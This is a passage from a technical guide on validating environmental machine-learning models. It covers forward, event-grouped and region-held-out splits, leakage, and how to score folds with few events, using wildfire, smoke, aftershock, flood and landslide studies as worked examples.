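A forward split tests a model on later dates but in the same places, so a model that has memorised where fires usually happen can score well on every later season.

In an invented district of 1,000 cells, the same 50 cells, near a railway and a campsite, have half of the fires every year. A model that always flags those 50 cells and ignores the weather has a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of about 0.05. Its ROC-AUC is 0.725, counting ties as half as in the example of the dry and wet regions, and will be about the same in every future year.

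For the agency that manages this district, 0.725 is a valid score because the railway will still be there next summer, and patrolling those 50 cells is sensible. The score is not useful to a neighbouring agency, which needs to know how well the model rates cells it has never seen.

The California model in *PyroAdapt* openly uses such knowledge. It trains on 2002 to 2021 and forecasts 2022 on the same 666 cells. Its inputs include each cell's coordinates and its fire rate, calculated only from earlier years so that the test year's fires can't leak into it. With 34 warnings a day, the best version found about 3,210 of the 14,760 positive cell-days, or 22%, whereas random warnings would have found 5%. The test doesn't show how much of this gain would remain in a state without two decades of fire records.

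### One training season in Canada

In *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling*, Chen, Saha and Wang (2026) trained a random forest on one Canadian fire season, 2021, and applied it unchanged to the next three. To estimate whether a 180 m pixel is burning on a given day, the model uses 16 predictors covering terrain, road density, and that day's weather and fire-danger indices. All four seasons run from about 30 May to 7 September, so nearly nine months separate the last training day from the first test day.

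| Score | 2022 season | 2023 season | 2024 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| PR-AUC | 0.903 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| F1 | 0.879 | 0.844 | 0.910 |
| Accuracy | 0.812 | 0.750 | 0.844 |

ROC-AUC fell after the first test season, but the three scores aren't enough to tell whether the model's age caused the drop. The 2023 season set a national record for burned area, and 2022 may have been easier to predict. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could train a second model on 2021 and 2022 and compare both models on 2023. They also give no score for a random split of the 2021 data, so we don't know how much, if at all, one would have inflated the result.

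PR-AUC rose while ROC-AUC fell, which points to a high share of fires in the test data, and the F1 and accuracy figures confirm it. With errors in 18.8% of the 2022 records and an F1 of 0.879, true positives must make up about 68% of that year's records. The same calculation gives 68% for 2023 and 79% for 2024. At least two thirds of the test records were therefore burning pixels, probably because the records come from a dataset of daily fire growth. This puts the chance level for PR-AUC at 0.68 or higher, so the scores are weak evidence that the classifier can find rare fires in a mostly unburned country.

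In two smaller ways, the test also uses information that a forecaster would lack. The model uses weather from the day it predicts, which is why Chen and colleagues call their simulations retrospective. They also filled missing values in the later data with medians from those same data, so a value filled in for June may depend on data from August. This filling probably has a small effect, and using medians from the training period would remove it.

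### Three test years in Yosemite

The Yosemite part of *PyroAdapt* shows how much a score can depend on the test year. The researchers used rolling splits on a grid of nine quarter-degree cells, with training data that ended in 2018, 2019 and 2020 and tests on the year that followed. Each test year has about 3,285 cell-days. The scores below are for the basic model, before any adaptation to the test year, averaged over three training runs:

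| Test year | Positive cell-days | Prevalence | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC ÷ prevalence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92 | 2.8% | 0.679 | 0.044 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 2020 | 540 | 16.4% | 0.813 | 0.437 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| 2021 | 363 | 11.1% | 0.701 | 0.205 | 1.9 | 0.56 |

PR-AUC was ten times higher in 2020 than in 2019. Most of the increase came from the larger number of fires, because prevalence was about six times higher and the chance level of PR-AUC rises with prevalence. The rest came from the model ranking cell-days better in 2020. A single forward split ending in 2019 would have given a recall of 0.74, while one ending in 2018 would have given 0.38.

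The researchers spread each label to neighbouring cells, so one fire can produce several positive cell-days, and a fire in the middle cell makes all nine cells positive. The 363 positive cell-days in 2021 fall on only 57 dates. The effective sample size for judging chance variation is therefore closer to 57 than to 363, and it could be smaller still if consecutive dates belong to the same fire.

Averaging PR-AUC over the three years hides these differences. The mean is 0.229, and 2020 contributes 64% of the total. Fine-tuning the model to rank fires above non-fires raised the mean to 0.243. More than half of that gain came from 2020, when PR-AUC rose by 0.024, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.075 across the basic model's three training runs for that year. ROC-AUC or the ratio of PR-AUC to prevalence gives a fairer comparison between years, and a table of yearly scores is better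 than any average.

The fine-tuning step also leaks information from the test year. It finds the historical days most similar to each day of the test year and trains on them. It uses no fire labels from the test year, but it needs the whole year's weather, which isn't available at the start of the year. An agency could repeat the step each day with the weather so far, but the published gains come from using the full year's weather.

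### Keeping whole fires together

A date split can still divide a fire that burns across the cut-off. An event-grouped split avoids this by keeping all the units from one event on the same side:

1. Link detections that belong to the same event. Pádua and colleagues, for example, merge satellite detections within 3 km and three days of each other.
2. Give all the units of an event the same group number.
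3. Give the non-events near the fire, on the days it burned, the same number, since they share its weather. Group the remaining non-events by place and week.
4. Assign whole groups to the training data or to a fold.
5. Cut any time windows only after step 4.

The smoke study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, is a detailed example. The task is to forecast hourly concentrations of PM2.5, the fine particles in smoke, up to 24 hours ahead from the previous 48 hours. If a plain date split falls in the middle of a long fire, the model trains on the fire's early weeks and is tested on its later weeks, when the smoke source and monitor are the same and the weather is similar.

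The researchers paired each of 1,375 fires with the nearest air-quality monitor, up to 100 km away, and kept the 891 pairs with at least 72 continuous hours of data. They sorted the resulting sequences into five groups by peak concentration and split each group evenly across five folds, so that every fold had a similar share of severe smoke. After assigning the folds, they cut the sequences into 277,866 windows, each starting six hours after the last. Although they call the method leave-one-incident-out, each round holds out about 180 sequences.

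The balancing kept the folds similar, with average peaks between 128 and 147 µg/m³ and unhealthy air in 18% to 23% of windows. Balance matters for rare events because a single fold without severe smoke would have made the scores for hazardous air meaningless.

But grouping by fire doesn't fully separate the training and test data, because several fires can share a monitor, and in one case 84 do. The dataset has 650,091 distinct hourly measurements, which become 1,726,019 records when attached to fires, so the average measurement appears 2.7 times. If two fires burn at the same time near one monitor and land in different folds, the same measurements appear in both training and test. Putting fires that share a monitor and overlap in time into one group prevents this.

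The overlap could affect the study's main finding. A small recurrent network trained on the smoke data had an average error of 5.16 µg/m³, while the best large pretrained model, used without further training, had 5.56. Only a model trained on these data can benefit from the repeated hours, so the overlap may explain part of the gap. The researchers argue that a date split would have made the pretrained models look better, but they didn't run one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

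Event grouping also doesn't account for the order of events, so a model tested on a fire from 2015 may have trained on fires from 2024. A stricter test for forecasting next year's smoke would hold out whole fires and train the model only on earlier ones.

### Aftershocks and related earthquakes

In seismology, a dispute over a well-known neural network was partly about what counts as one event. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used the network to predict where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake, or mainshock. They divided the crust within 100 km of each rupture, down to a depth of 50 km, into cubes 5 km on a side. A cube counted as positive if it had at least one aftershock within a year. The inputs were the stress changes the mainshock caused in each cube.

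The data contained 199 slip models, estimates of how far each part of a fault moved, for 118 mainshocks. Because some mainshocks had several slip models, the team split the data by mainshock, with about 75% drawn at random for training. On the test earthquakes, the network had a ROC-AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress change, the classic measure of whether an earthquake brings nearby faults closer to failure. The network's precision at a threshold of 0.5 was only 6%, while about 1.8% of the training cubes had aftershocks.

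Splitting by mainshock keeps different slip models of one earthquake in the same set, but large earthquakes can be related. The data include the Joshua Tree and Landers earthquakes, which struck neighbouring parts of southern California two months apart in 1992. Some Landers aftershocks also fall within Joshua Tree's one-year window. If a random draw puts one of these mainshocks in the training set and the other in the test set, the same small earthquakes can cause the same ground to be labelled positive in both.

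The data scientist Rajiv Shah publicly raised the problem of leakage and, in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), criticised the paper's use of deep learning. The accompanying code page, *aftershocks issues*, lists three findings. The network scored higher on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual. The way the two sets were constructed may have caused leakage. A network trained on 1,500 rows for two passes gave similar results to the original, which used 4.7 million.

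A higher test score is a warning sign of leakage but not proof, because some earthquakes are easier than others. The network's ROC-AUC was 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake and 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake, so a test set that happened to contain easier earthquakes could also produce a higher score.

DeVries and colleagues had themselves tested one kind of overlap, which arises when several slip models describe the same earthquake. They drew ten new datasets with a single slip model per mainshock and trained 20 networks on them, using two depth limits. The lowest ROC-AUC was 0.78, and the results were otherwise similar. Even with this check, two mainshocks from one sequence could still fall on opposite sides of the train-test split.

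The more damaging criticism concerned the baseline. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the 13,451-parameter network and then fitted a two-parameter logistic regression whose only input was the sum of the absolute stress changes in a cube. In their rerun, the regression matched the network's ROC-AUC of 0.85 and precision of 5.4%. The original paper had already reported an ROC-AUC of 0.847 for a single stress measure, the maximum change in shear stress.

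They then replaced stress with two quantities that seismologists can estimate soon after an earthquake, the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d, both in metres:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

This model had a ROC-AUC of 0.86. For an earthquake with 1 m of average slip, it gives a cube 5 km from the fault an aftershock probability of 0.83 and a cube 50 km away 0.33. These probabilities are too high for real use because the training data had equal numbers of positive and negative cubes. Most of the score therefore comes from aftershocks clustering near the fault, since the study volume extends 100 km from it and includes many distant cubes that are easy to reject.

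A model with two or three parameters is too small to memorise particular earthquakes, yet it scores as well as the network. Leakage from overlap between related mainshocks was a flaw in the design, but it probably explains little of the 0.849 score.

DeVries and Meade rejected Shah's criticism in a letter to *Nature*. According to the AI news site Synced (2019), they wrote that their goal was to gain insight into the pattern of aftershocks and that "We accomplished this goal." Their response addresses the study's purpose but doesn't settle whether the test set was independent. In October 2019, *Nature* published a version of the simple-model critique as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Meade. Mignan (2019) argued in *Forecasting aftershocks* that deep learning had made a simple problem too complicated.

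A forward split would have been awkward for these data. Each label takes a year to complete, so the training and test periods would have to be at least a year apart. The earthquake catalogue ended in November 2012, and for one mainshock that year the team had only about a month of aftershocks. The physics of stress is unlikely to change between decades, so holding out whole earthquake sequences is the more useful test here. The researchers would group mainshocks whose one-year windows and 100 km volumes overlap and assign each whole group to either training or testing.

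## Region-held-out testing: scoring a model where it has no data

To estimate how a model will do in a region with no training data, researchers hold out a whole region, such as a country, a province or the surroundings of one large fire, and score the model there. An agency with few fire records of its own needs this estimate when it borrows a model. A forward split doesn't provide it, because it tests the model on new dates in familiar places. Scores in the held-out region can fall a long way, as they did when Cheerala and colleagues applied their California models to inland districts.

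### The design

1. Divide the data into regions that match the planned use. A team that wants to lend its model to other countries should hold out countries.
2. Set one region aside as the test set, and remove any training data within a buffer around it.
3. Choose the model's settings and warning threshold on the other regions, holding out one of them at a time, so that the choice favours settings that work in new places.
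4. Train on all the other regions and score the model on the held-out one.
5. Repeat until every region has been the test set once, and report each region's score as well as the average.

An agency that borrows a model uses it in a new place and at a later date. To test both changes together, the model is trained only on the earlier years of the other regions and scored on the later years of the held-out region.

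A low score in a held-out region may only mean that fires there are hard to predict. For this reason *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (2026), which holds out each of three regions in turn to test forecasts of fire spread, compares models within a region and not raw scores across regions. Better still is to train a second model inside the held-out region, with spatial blocking, and score both models on the same test units:

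transfer loss = score of the local model − score of the borrowed model

A region-held-out test should change only the region. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (2026) trained its models on a site mapped at 2 m and tested them on one mapped at 10 m. Each input patch covered 25 times as much ground at the second site, so the test cannot separate the effect of the region from that of the map scale.

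### Two ways in which a region can be new

Spatial blocking within one region is an easier test than holding out a whole region, because the training blocks usually contain the same kinds of land, weather and fire as the test blocks. A new region may differ from the training data in its predictor values or in how those values relate to fire.

Covariate shift is a change in the predictor values while their relation to fire stays the same. Suppose a model learns from damp hill country where the moisture of dead grass and twigs never falls below 8%. In a drier region it falls to 4%. A decision tree has no training cases below 8%, so it groups 4% with 8% and gives them the same risk, although fire starts more easily at 4%.

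Concept shift is a change in the relation between the predictors and the risk. Where people start most fires, a cell 500 m from a road may be more likely to burn than a remote one. In boreal forest where lightning starts most of the large fires, the cell near the road may be less likely to burn, because crews can reach it quickly. A distance of 500 m is ordinary in both regions, but a model trained in one could rank the cells of the other in the wrong order.

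A team can detect covariate shift before it has any fire records from the new region by comparing predictor values there with those in the training data. Maps of a model's "area of applicability" use this idea. Detecting concept shift requires local fire records. More data from the old regions may not correct it, and the team needs local records or a predictor that accounts for the difference, such as the usual cause of ignition.

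### Four fires in Greece and Spain

Many recent wildfire models use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite images for each patch of ground. A large neural network, already trained on satellite archives, produces the embeddings. Researchers leave this network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, tested whether such classifiers still work in a region absent from the classifier's training data.

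Their main test uses four fires from 2023: Rhodes and Evros in Greece, Cáceres in mainland Spain and Tenerife in the Canary Islands. From the official map of each fire they drew 5,000 burned pixels of 10 m and 15,000 unburned control pixels, which lie in the surrounding mapped area at least 500 m from the burn. They then described each pixel in several ways:

- TESSERA, an embedding of 128 numbers
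- AlphaEarth, a Google embedding of 64 numbers
- yearly summaries of three vegetation and moisture indices from the Sentinel-2 satellites
- the land-cover class

The embeddings and indices come from the year before the fire, so they cannot contain its scar. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each number one weight.

To score classifiers inside a fire, Stark and colleagues grouped the pixels into 5 km blocks and ran five-fold cross-validation. Each fire had only 39 to 90 blocks, so the result depended on which blocks landed in which fold, and they repeated the test with 21 different allocations. On Rhodes, the ROC-AUC of the TESSERA classifier ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 depending only on the allocation. The default split in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gave a score near the top of that range.

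Changing the library's random seed would not have revealed the problem. For Rhodes, 21 seeds produced only three distinct splits because the function shuffles only blocks with similar shares of burned pixels. Reporting the spread over seeds would have made the score look far more certain than it was.

For the held-out score, they trained the classifier on the other three fires and scored it on the same folds. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the 21 allocations:

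| Fire | TESSERA, inside | TESSERA, held out | AlphaEarth, inside | AlphaEarth, held out | Indices, inside | Indices, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes | 0.825 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 0.632 |
| Evros | 0.853 | 0.674 | 0.850 | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.718 |
| Cáceres | 0.824 | 0.697 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.662 |
| Tenerife | 0.958 | 0.793 | 0.969 | 0.793 | 0.887 | 0.831 |
| Average | 0.865 | 0.690 | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.711 |

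Within a fire, the TESSERA and AlphaEarth embeddings beat the indices by 0.05 to 0.13 in ROC-AUC. The lead was about the same with a 1 km buffer, and it remained with boosted trees. In a new region, ROC-AUC fell on average by 0.18 for TESSERA, 0.15 for AlphaEarth and 0.06 for the indices, which left all three close to 0.70. A team that relied on spatial blocking would have chosen an embedding and expected a ROC-AUC of about 0.86, but in a new region it would have got about the same result as with the much simpler indices.

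The indices and TESSERA tied overall in the held-out tests. The indices beat TESSERA by about 0.04 on three fires and lost by about the same on Cáceres. When Stark and colleagues resampled the blocks to estimate uncertainty, the difference was clear only on Evros, where the indices did better, and on Cáceres, where TESSERA did.

Another baseline failed in a way that fits covariate shift. Its inputs included the number of cloud-free images used to compute each pixel's indices. The median count was 228 for Cáceres, 122 for the two Greek fires and 58 for Tenerife. Boosted trees trained on the other three fires split on these counts and scored 0.34 on Cáceres, well below chance. Without the counts, they scored 0.65.

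### Why the embeddings lost their lead

The embeddings might lack the information needed in a new region, or the classifier might have learned a rule that does not hold there. To tell these explanations apart, Stark and colleagues gave the classifier a few labelled blocks from the target fire. With eight blocks and no data from other fires, TESSERA was again ahead of the indices, by 0.12 on Rhodes and 0.04 on each of the other fires. With sixteen blocks, it recovered most of its full lead.

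Adding the 59,000 labelled pixels from the other three fires to the eight blocks made the TESSERA classifier worse on every fire. With sixteen blocks, the drop in score reached 0.10 on one fire. The embeddings therefore contained the needed information, but the rule learned from the other fires interfered with the local one, as expected under concept shift.

This experiment is useful for diagnosis but not for forecasting, because the labelled blocks come from the fire the classifier has to predict, and an agency would have those labels only after the fire.

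Stark and colleagues also compared the weights directly. A linear classifier's weights form a vector, w, and the cosine measures how far two such vectors point the same way:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| × |w₂|)

The cosine between two sets of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The cosine between the weights fitted inside one fire and those fitted on the other three was 0.12 to 0.22 with TESSERA and 0.03 to 0.41 with AlphaEarth. Two random vectors of 128 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero, so the TESSERA weights were only slightly more alike than random vectors would be.

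Cosines can mislead when predictors overlap, because different weights can then rank pixels in the same order, so the scores are stronger evidence. On Rhodes, the part of the local TESSERA rule that the other fires did not share had a ROC-AUC of 0.837 by itself, almost the same as the full rule's 0.843, while the shared part had 0.594. For the indices, Stark and colleagues conclude that the shared part accounts for most of the skill. Their figures support this for Rhodes and Tenerife, but the local part scored higher on Evros and Cáceres.

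The part of the TESSERA rule that does transfer is a very strong penalty on large weights, which raised the average held-out score from 0.69 to 0.73, level with the indices. This setting could be found by leaving out one training fire at a time, as in step 3 of the design. Blocked tests inside a fire would have favoured using all 128 numbers. A reported search of this kind changed held-out scores by at most 0.02, perhaps because it did not include such strong penalties.

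### Two fires near Athens, one year apart

The four main fires all burned in 2023, so they cannot show how well a classifier performs in a later year. Stark and colleagues added two fires in Attica, the region around Athens. One burned on Mount Parnitha in August 2023 and the other around Varnavas, 12 km away, in August 2024. A classifier trained on Parnitha and tested on Varnavas uses only data from before the second fire, so it forecasts which land would burn.

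| Training data | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnavas itself, blocked | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.814 |
| Parnitha | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| One distant fire (range of four) | 0.628–0.721 | 0.616–0.758 | 0.638–0.790 |
| All four distant fires | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| Parnitha and all four distant fires | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.771 |

With TESSERA, the Parnitha classifier scored only 0.04 lower than a classifier trained at Varnavas. Stark and colleagues conclude that one mapped fire in a region is enough to forecast where later fires there will burn, but that a model trained elsewhere cannot be relied on in a region with no mapped fire.

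The table only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. When trained on the four distant fires together, TESSERA scored 0.765, almost the same as when trained on the nearby fire, and the indices scored 0.772. The best borrowed classifier used the indices trained on Evros alone and scored 0.790, but nobody could have known in advance to pick Evros. The uncertainty is also large, since Varnavas has only 20 blocks and its blocked TESSERA score had a standard deviation of 0.09 across allocations.

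In the reverse direction, from Varnavas to Parnitha, TESSERA lost 0.29, so being close in space and time was not enough.

The study covers only six fires, all in Mediterranean or Canary Island landscapes. One in four sampled pixels had burned, so the study cannot estimate precision at a realistic prevalence. It also compares burned land with the land around the same fire, so it measures how well a classifier can tell which ground burned once a fire was in the area, rather than how well it can predict where and when fires will start.

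### Better transfer in Australia

A second study of AlphaEarth found much better transfer, at least over short distances. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping*, Zhuang, Hobeichi and colleagues (2026) trained models in the state of Victoria and applied them unchanged to eight other Australian sites. They labelled a 1 km cell as a fire cell if a satellite detected fire there at any time from 2017 to 2025, and chose an equal number of non-fire cells at least 3 km from any fire cell. They compared the embeddings with 22 physical variables such as rainfall, slope and wind.

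They report each site's ROC-AUC as a percentage change from the Victorian score. Victorian scores averaged about 0.95 for the physical variables and 0.94 for the embeddings, which gives these approximate values:

| Site | Fire cells | Physical variables | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 613 | 0.70 (−27%) | 0.98 (+4%) |
| Western Sydney and Blue Mountains | 1,292 | 0.74 (−22%) | 0.92 (−2%) |
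| Kangaroo Island, South Australia | 792 | 0.67 (−30%) | 0.68 (−28%) |
| Leeuwin–Boranup, Western Australia | 138 | 0.61 (−36%) | 0.65 (−31%) |
| Forcett–Dunalley, Tasmania | 36 | 0.56 (−41%) | 0.74 (−21%) |
| Beaudesert, southern Queensland | 305 | 0.53 (−45%) | 0.68 (−28%) |
| Kuranda, northern Queensland | 410 | 0.52 (−46%) | 0.60 (−36%) |
| Alice Springs, central Australia | 375 | 0.59 (−38%) | 0.53 (−43%) |

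At the two sites nearest to Victoria in distance and climate, the embeddings kept almost all their skill. At the other six they scored between 0.53 and 0.74, much like the embeddings in Greece and Spain. At Alice Springs and Kuranda, recall at the usual threshold fell by about 98%, so the models flagged almost no fires.

The Victorian scores come from random splits, so neighbouring 1 km cells appear in both training and test data. Part of each drop would probably have appeared under spatial blocking within Victoria too. The random split is therefore a poor baseline for measuring transfer loss, although Zhuang and colleagues defend it as a fair test of a map that fills gaps between known cells.

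The good results near Victoria can also be explained without any forecasting skill. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the embeddings over 2017 to 2025, the same years as the fires, so the embeddings can contain the fires' scars, as in the Portuguese study. *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping* (2026) shows that yearly embeddings record fire damage clearly enough to map burned land. The physical variables contain much less of this information because their only vegetation index is the highest greenness over the nine years, which a single burned year barely changes.

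Two details fit this explanation. About 28% of the Victorian fire cells date from 2020, and when Zhuang and colleagues let their models weight the years separately, several gave 2020 an unusually high weight. But Kangaroo Island also burned heavily in the summer of 2019–2020, and the embeddings did no better there than the physical variables, so scars are unlikely to be the full explanation. Zhuang and colleagues accept that a test would have to leave out 2020 or separate the data from before and after each fire, but they did not run one. Stark and colleagues used only data from before each fire, so the drop they found is the safer guide for a forecaster.

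### New year, new region, or both: Canada

In *DailyWildfireCAN*, Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) built a region-held-out test into a public dataset for predicting which 90 m pixels around an active fire will burn the next day. They grouped the fires of 2017 to 2024 into ten regions and held out two, one in the west and one in the east. They also removed every fire within 50 km of the held-out regions from the training and validation data, and kept all of 2024 for testing.

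This gives three test sets. The last row of the table shows the best model's PR-AUC divided by that of a simple rule that expands yesterday's fire by one pixel on every side.

| | New year, familiar regions | Same years, new regions | New year, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 304 | 383 | 56 |
| Best model using one day of data | 0.287 | 0.233 | 0.192 |
| Best model using three days of data | 0.352 | 0.306 | 0.259 |
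| One-pixel rule | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| Best model ÷ one-pixel rule | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The best model's PR-AUC was 13% lower in the test on new regions than in the test on a new year, and 26% lower when both changed. But the one-pixel rule, which isn't trained, also scored 23% lower in the new regions, so those fires were probably harder to predict for any method. Relative to the rule, the best model did slightly better there. Only the test that changed both year and regions shows a loss in both PR-AUC and performance relative to the rule, and it has just 56 fires. Ettahri and colleagues did not train a local model in the held-out regions, so the transfer loss remains unknown.

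The score also depends on which regions are held out. A separate ten-fold test of one model held out each region in turn and gave a mean PR-AUC of 0.304, with a standard deviation of 0.072. The same model had scored 0.194 on the two fixed regions. The two figures are averaged differently, but a gap this large suggests that the fixed regions are harder than most. Scores varied by region even in the 2024 tests, where most fires were in regions represented in the training data. A standard network scored 0.192 in Alberta and 0.357 in Manitoba.

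Some predictors generalised better than others. Ettahri and colleagues trained a network on one group of predictors at a time, together with the current extent of the fire. Forest structure, such as tree height and species, gave the best score in familiar regions (0.243) but the worst in the test with a new year and new regions (0.123), where it scored below the one-pixel rule. The score for vegetation greenness fell only from 0.206 to 0.183. Forest structure changes slowly and differs between regions, so a network can use it to recognise a place, much as the random forest did in the biomass study.

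### What separates success from failure

Similar climate helps a classifier transfer, as the Australian sites show, but distance and borders are poor guides to similarity. When Stark and colleagues trained TESSERA classifiers on single fires, the two Greek fires, Rhodes and Evros, were each other's worst training source, and the best source for both was Tenerife, an Atlantic island thousands of kilometres away.

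Stark and colleagues explain that transfer depends on how similar two fires are in the contrast between burned and unburned land. On Tenerife, pine forest burned and the controls were mostly shrub, bare lava, buildings and coast, so land-cover class alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.81. Classifiers trained on Evros scored 0.75 to 0.85 there. Because the controls are part of the contrast, the choice of controls can raise or lower a transfer score even if the fires behave in the same way. Matching controls by land cover would show how much of the loss comes from this, which Stark and colleagues leave to future work.

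*From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* found that how hard a region is for a model trained there does not directly determine how well models trained in other regions perform there.

The number of training regions may matter most, and the fire studies have very few. Going from one training fire to three raised AlphaEarth's average held-out score by about 0.08 and TESSERA's by only 0.01. With three training fires, a classifier has little chance to learn which relations hold everywhere and which are local.

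### Floods on rivers without gauges

Flood forecasters can learn from thousands of rivers with gauges that measure the flow every day, but many flood-prone rivers have none, so a model has to forecast for basins that supplied no training data. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) compared a machine-learning model with the Global Flood Awareness System, the main public system of its kind. In basins without gauges, the model's forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as the older system's estimates for the current day.

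*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) gives recent numbers for individual rivers. The researchers split 892 gauges into two random halves, trained one model on each half and scored every gauge with the model that had not seen it, for 2010 to 2024. Their main score is the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, a is the ratio of their standard deviations and b is the ratio of their averages. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores about −0.41. The median score over the unseen gauges was 0.60, so the models followed the daily flow fairly well.

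The result for floods was much weaker, with an average F1 of 0.185 across floods ranging from those expected every year or two to a once-in-500-years event. If precision and recall were equal, the models would miss more than four floods in five, and more than four warnings in five would be false. The study describes this as good detection, but a good score for daily flow comes mostly from ordinary days and is little evidence of skill on rare ones.

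Some models are tested only on rivers that were in their training data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained a global model on 18,588 gauges, and Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, report a median of 0.66 on a modified version of the KGE for 2021 to 2024. All the test gauges had supplied training data from earlier years. They chose this design because few gauges have records after 2015, and holding some of those out of training would have left too small a test set. The difference between 0.66 and 0.60 does not measure how much accuracy a model loses on rivers without gauges, because the rivers, years and scores differ.

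Taccari and colleagues also found near-duplicate gauges, which matter for any test on unseen gauges. Their data came from several providers, and some gauges measured almost the same stretch of river. They compared every pair whose drainage areas overlapped by at least 70% and removed 2,007 gauges whose flow records were nearly identical to another's. A random split into halves has a 50% chance of separating a gauge from its near-duplicate, and the test would then treat its river as ungauged even though the model had trained on nearly the same record. To test a model for a country with no gauges, researchers would have to hold out whole river systems.

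## Scores from blocks that contain few events

Holding out whole blocks, years or regions keeps most near-duplicates out of the training data, but it leaves few separate events to test on. In the Peruvian landslide study, Quiroz's 15,000 landslide pixels came from only 25 landslides. Blocked validation divides those 25 landslides among the folds, so some folds may get one landslide or none.

### Folds with no events

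Recall is the number of events the model flagged divided by the total number of events, so in a fold without events it is 0/0, which is undefined. ROC-AUC is also undefined, because there are no pairs of an event and a non-event to compare. The false positive rate is still defined, so such a fold can show how often the model raises false alarms in areas without events.

Suppose a region has ten fires, each in its own block, and a researcher randomly assigns each block to one of five folds. The chance that a particular fold gets no fires is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and the chance that at least one of the five gets none is 48%. With ten folds, at least one will almost certainly contain no fires.

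The treatment of an empty fold changes the score. In this invented example, a model catches seven of the ten fires:

| Fold | Fires | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The average recall is 0.79 without fold 5, where recall is undefined. Some software sets an undefined recall to 0, which lowers the average to 0.63. Counting the fires across all folds gives a recall of 7/10, or 0.70.

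Quiroz excluded folds with only one class from the average ROC-AUC and PR-AUC and describes this as conservative. Excluding them avoids inventing a score, but the average then covers less of the map and ignores any false alarms in folds without landslides. Readers need to know how many folds remained.

A score from a fold with very few cases means little. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict whether chemical compounds are biologically active, describes a test fold with two active compounds and one inactive one. ROC-AUC on that fold can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the scores of a classifier that guesses at random have a standard deviation of 0.41. One model scored 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56 on the dataset's three folds. Its average is 0.42, worse than chance, because the fold with three compounds counts as much as the others.

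### Balancing the folds

The simplest remedy is to balance the folds before training. The researcher sorts the blocks by number of events and, starting with the block that has the most, assigns each one to the fold with the fewest events so far. The researcher should count separate fires, not burned pixels. Balancing doesn't leak information, because the labels are used only to group the blocks and the model still never trains on the test fold.

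Balancing can't help if one block contains most of the events or if there are more folds than events. Balancing also makes the folds more alike than real districts are, so the spread of scores across balanced folds understates how much a model's score would vary between districts.

### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

Researchers can calculate a score in each fold and average the results, or pool the predictions from all folds and calculate one score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, gives an example with a fold of 10 cases and a fold of 90. F1 is 66.7% in the small fold and 80.0% in the large one. Averaging the two scores gives 73.3%, while pooling the predictions gives 79.6%.

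According to the guide, the pooled score estimates performance on a random case, and the average of group scores estimates performance in a random group. An agency that wants to know what share of its fires a model would flag needs the pooled recall. A developer who plans to provide a model to many districts needs recall averaged over districts.

Pooling is riskier for ROC-AUC, because ROC-AUC then compares scores across folds. Each fold has its own model, and one model may give higher scores overall than another. For example, fold A has three fires in 100 cell-days, and fold B has one in 100. If the models have learned nothing and give every cell-day the share of fires in their training data, the model for fold A, trained on B, gives 0.01, and the model for fold B, trained on A, gives 0.03. Within each fold all the scores tie, so ROC-AUC is 0.5. In the pooled data, three of the four fires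 have the lower score, and ROC-AUC is 0.37. A fold with more than its share of fires leaves fewer for training, which lowers the scores of its own fires.

*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that this bias can be large, especially when each fold is a single case. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of what eye movements reveal about readers, measured the bias by shuffling the labels so that no model could have skill. In one task, the pooled ROC-AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones. On the real labels with balanced folds, pooled and averaged scores typically differed by 0.002, and by at most 0.051.

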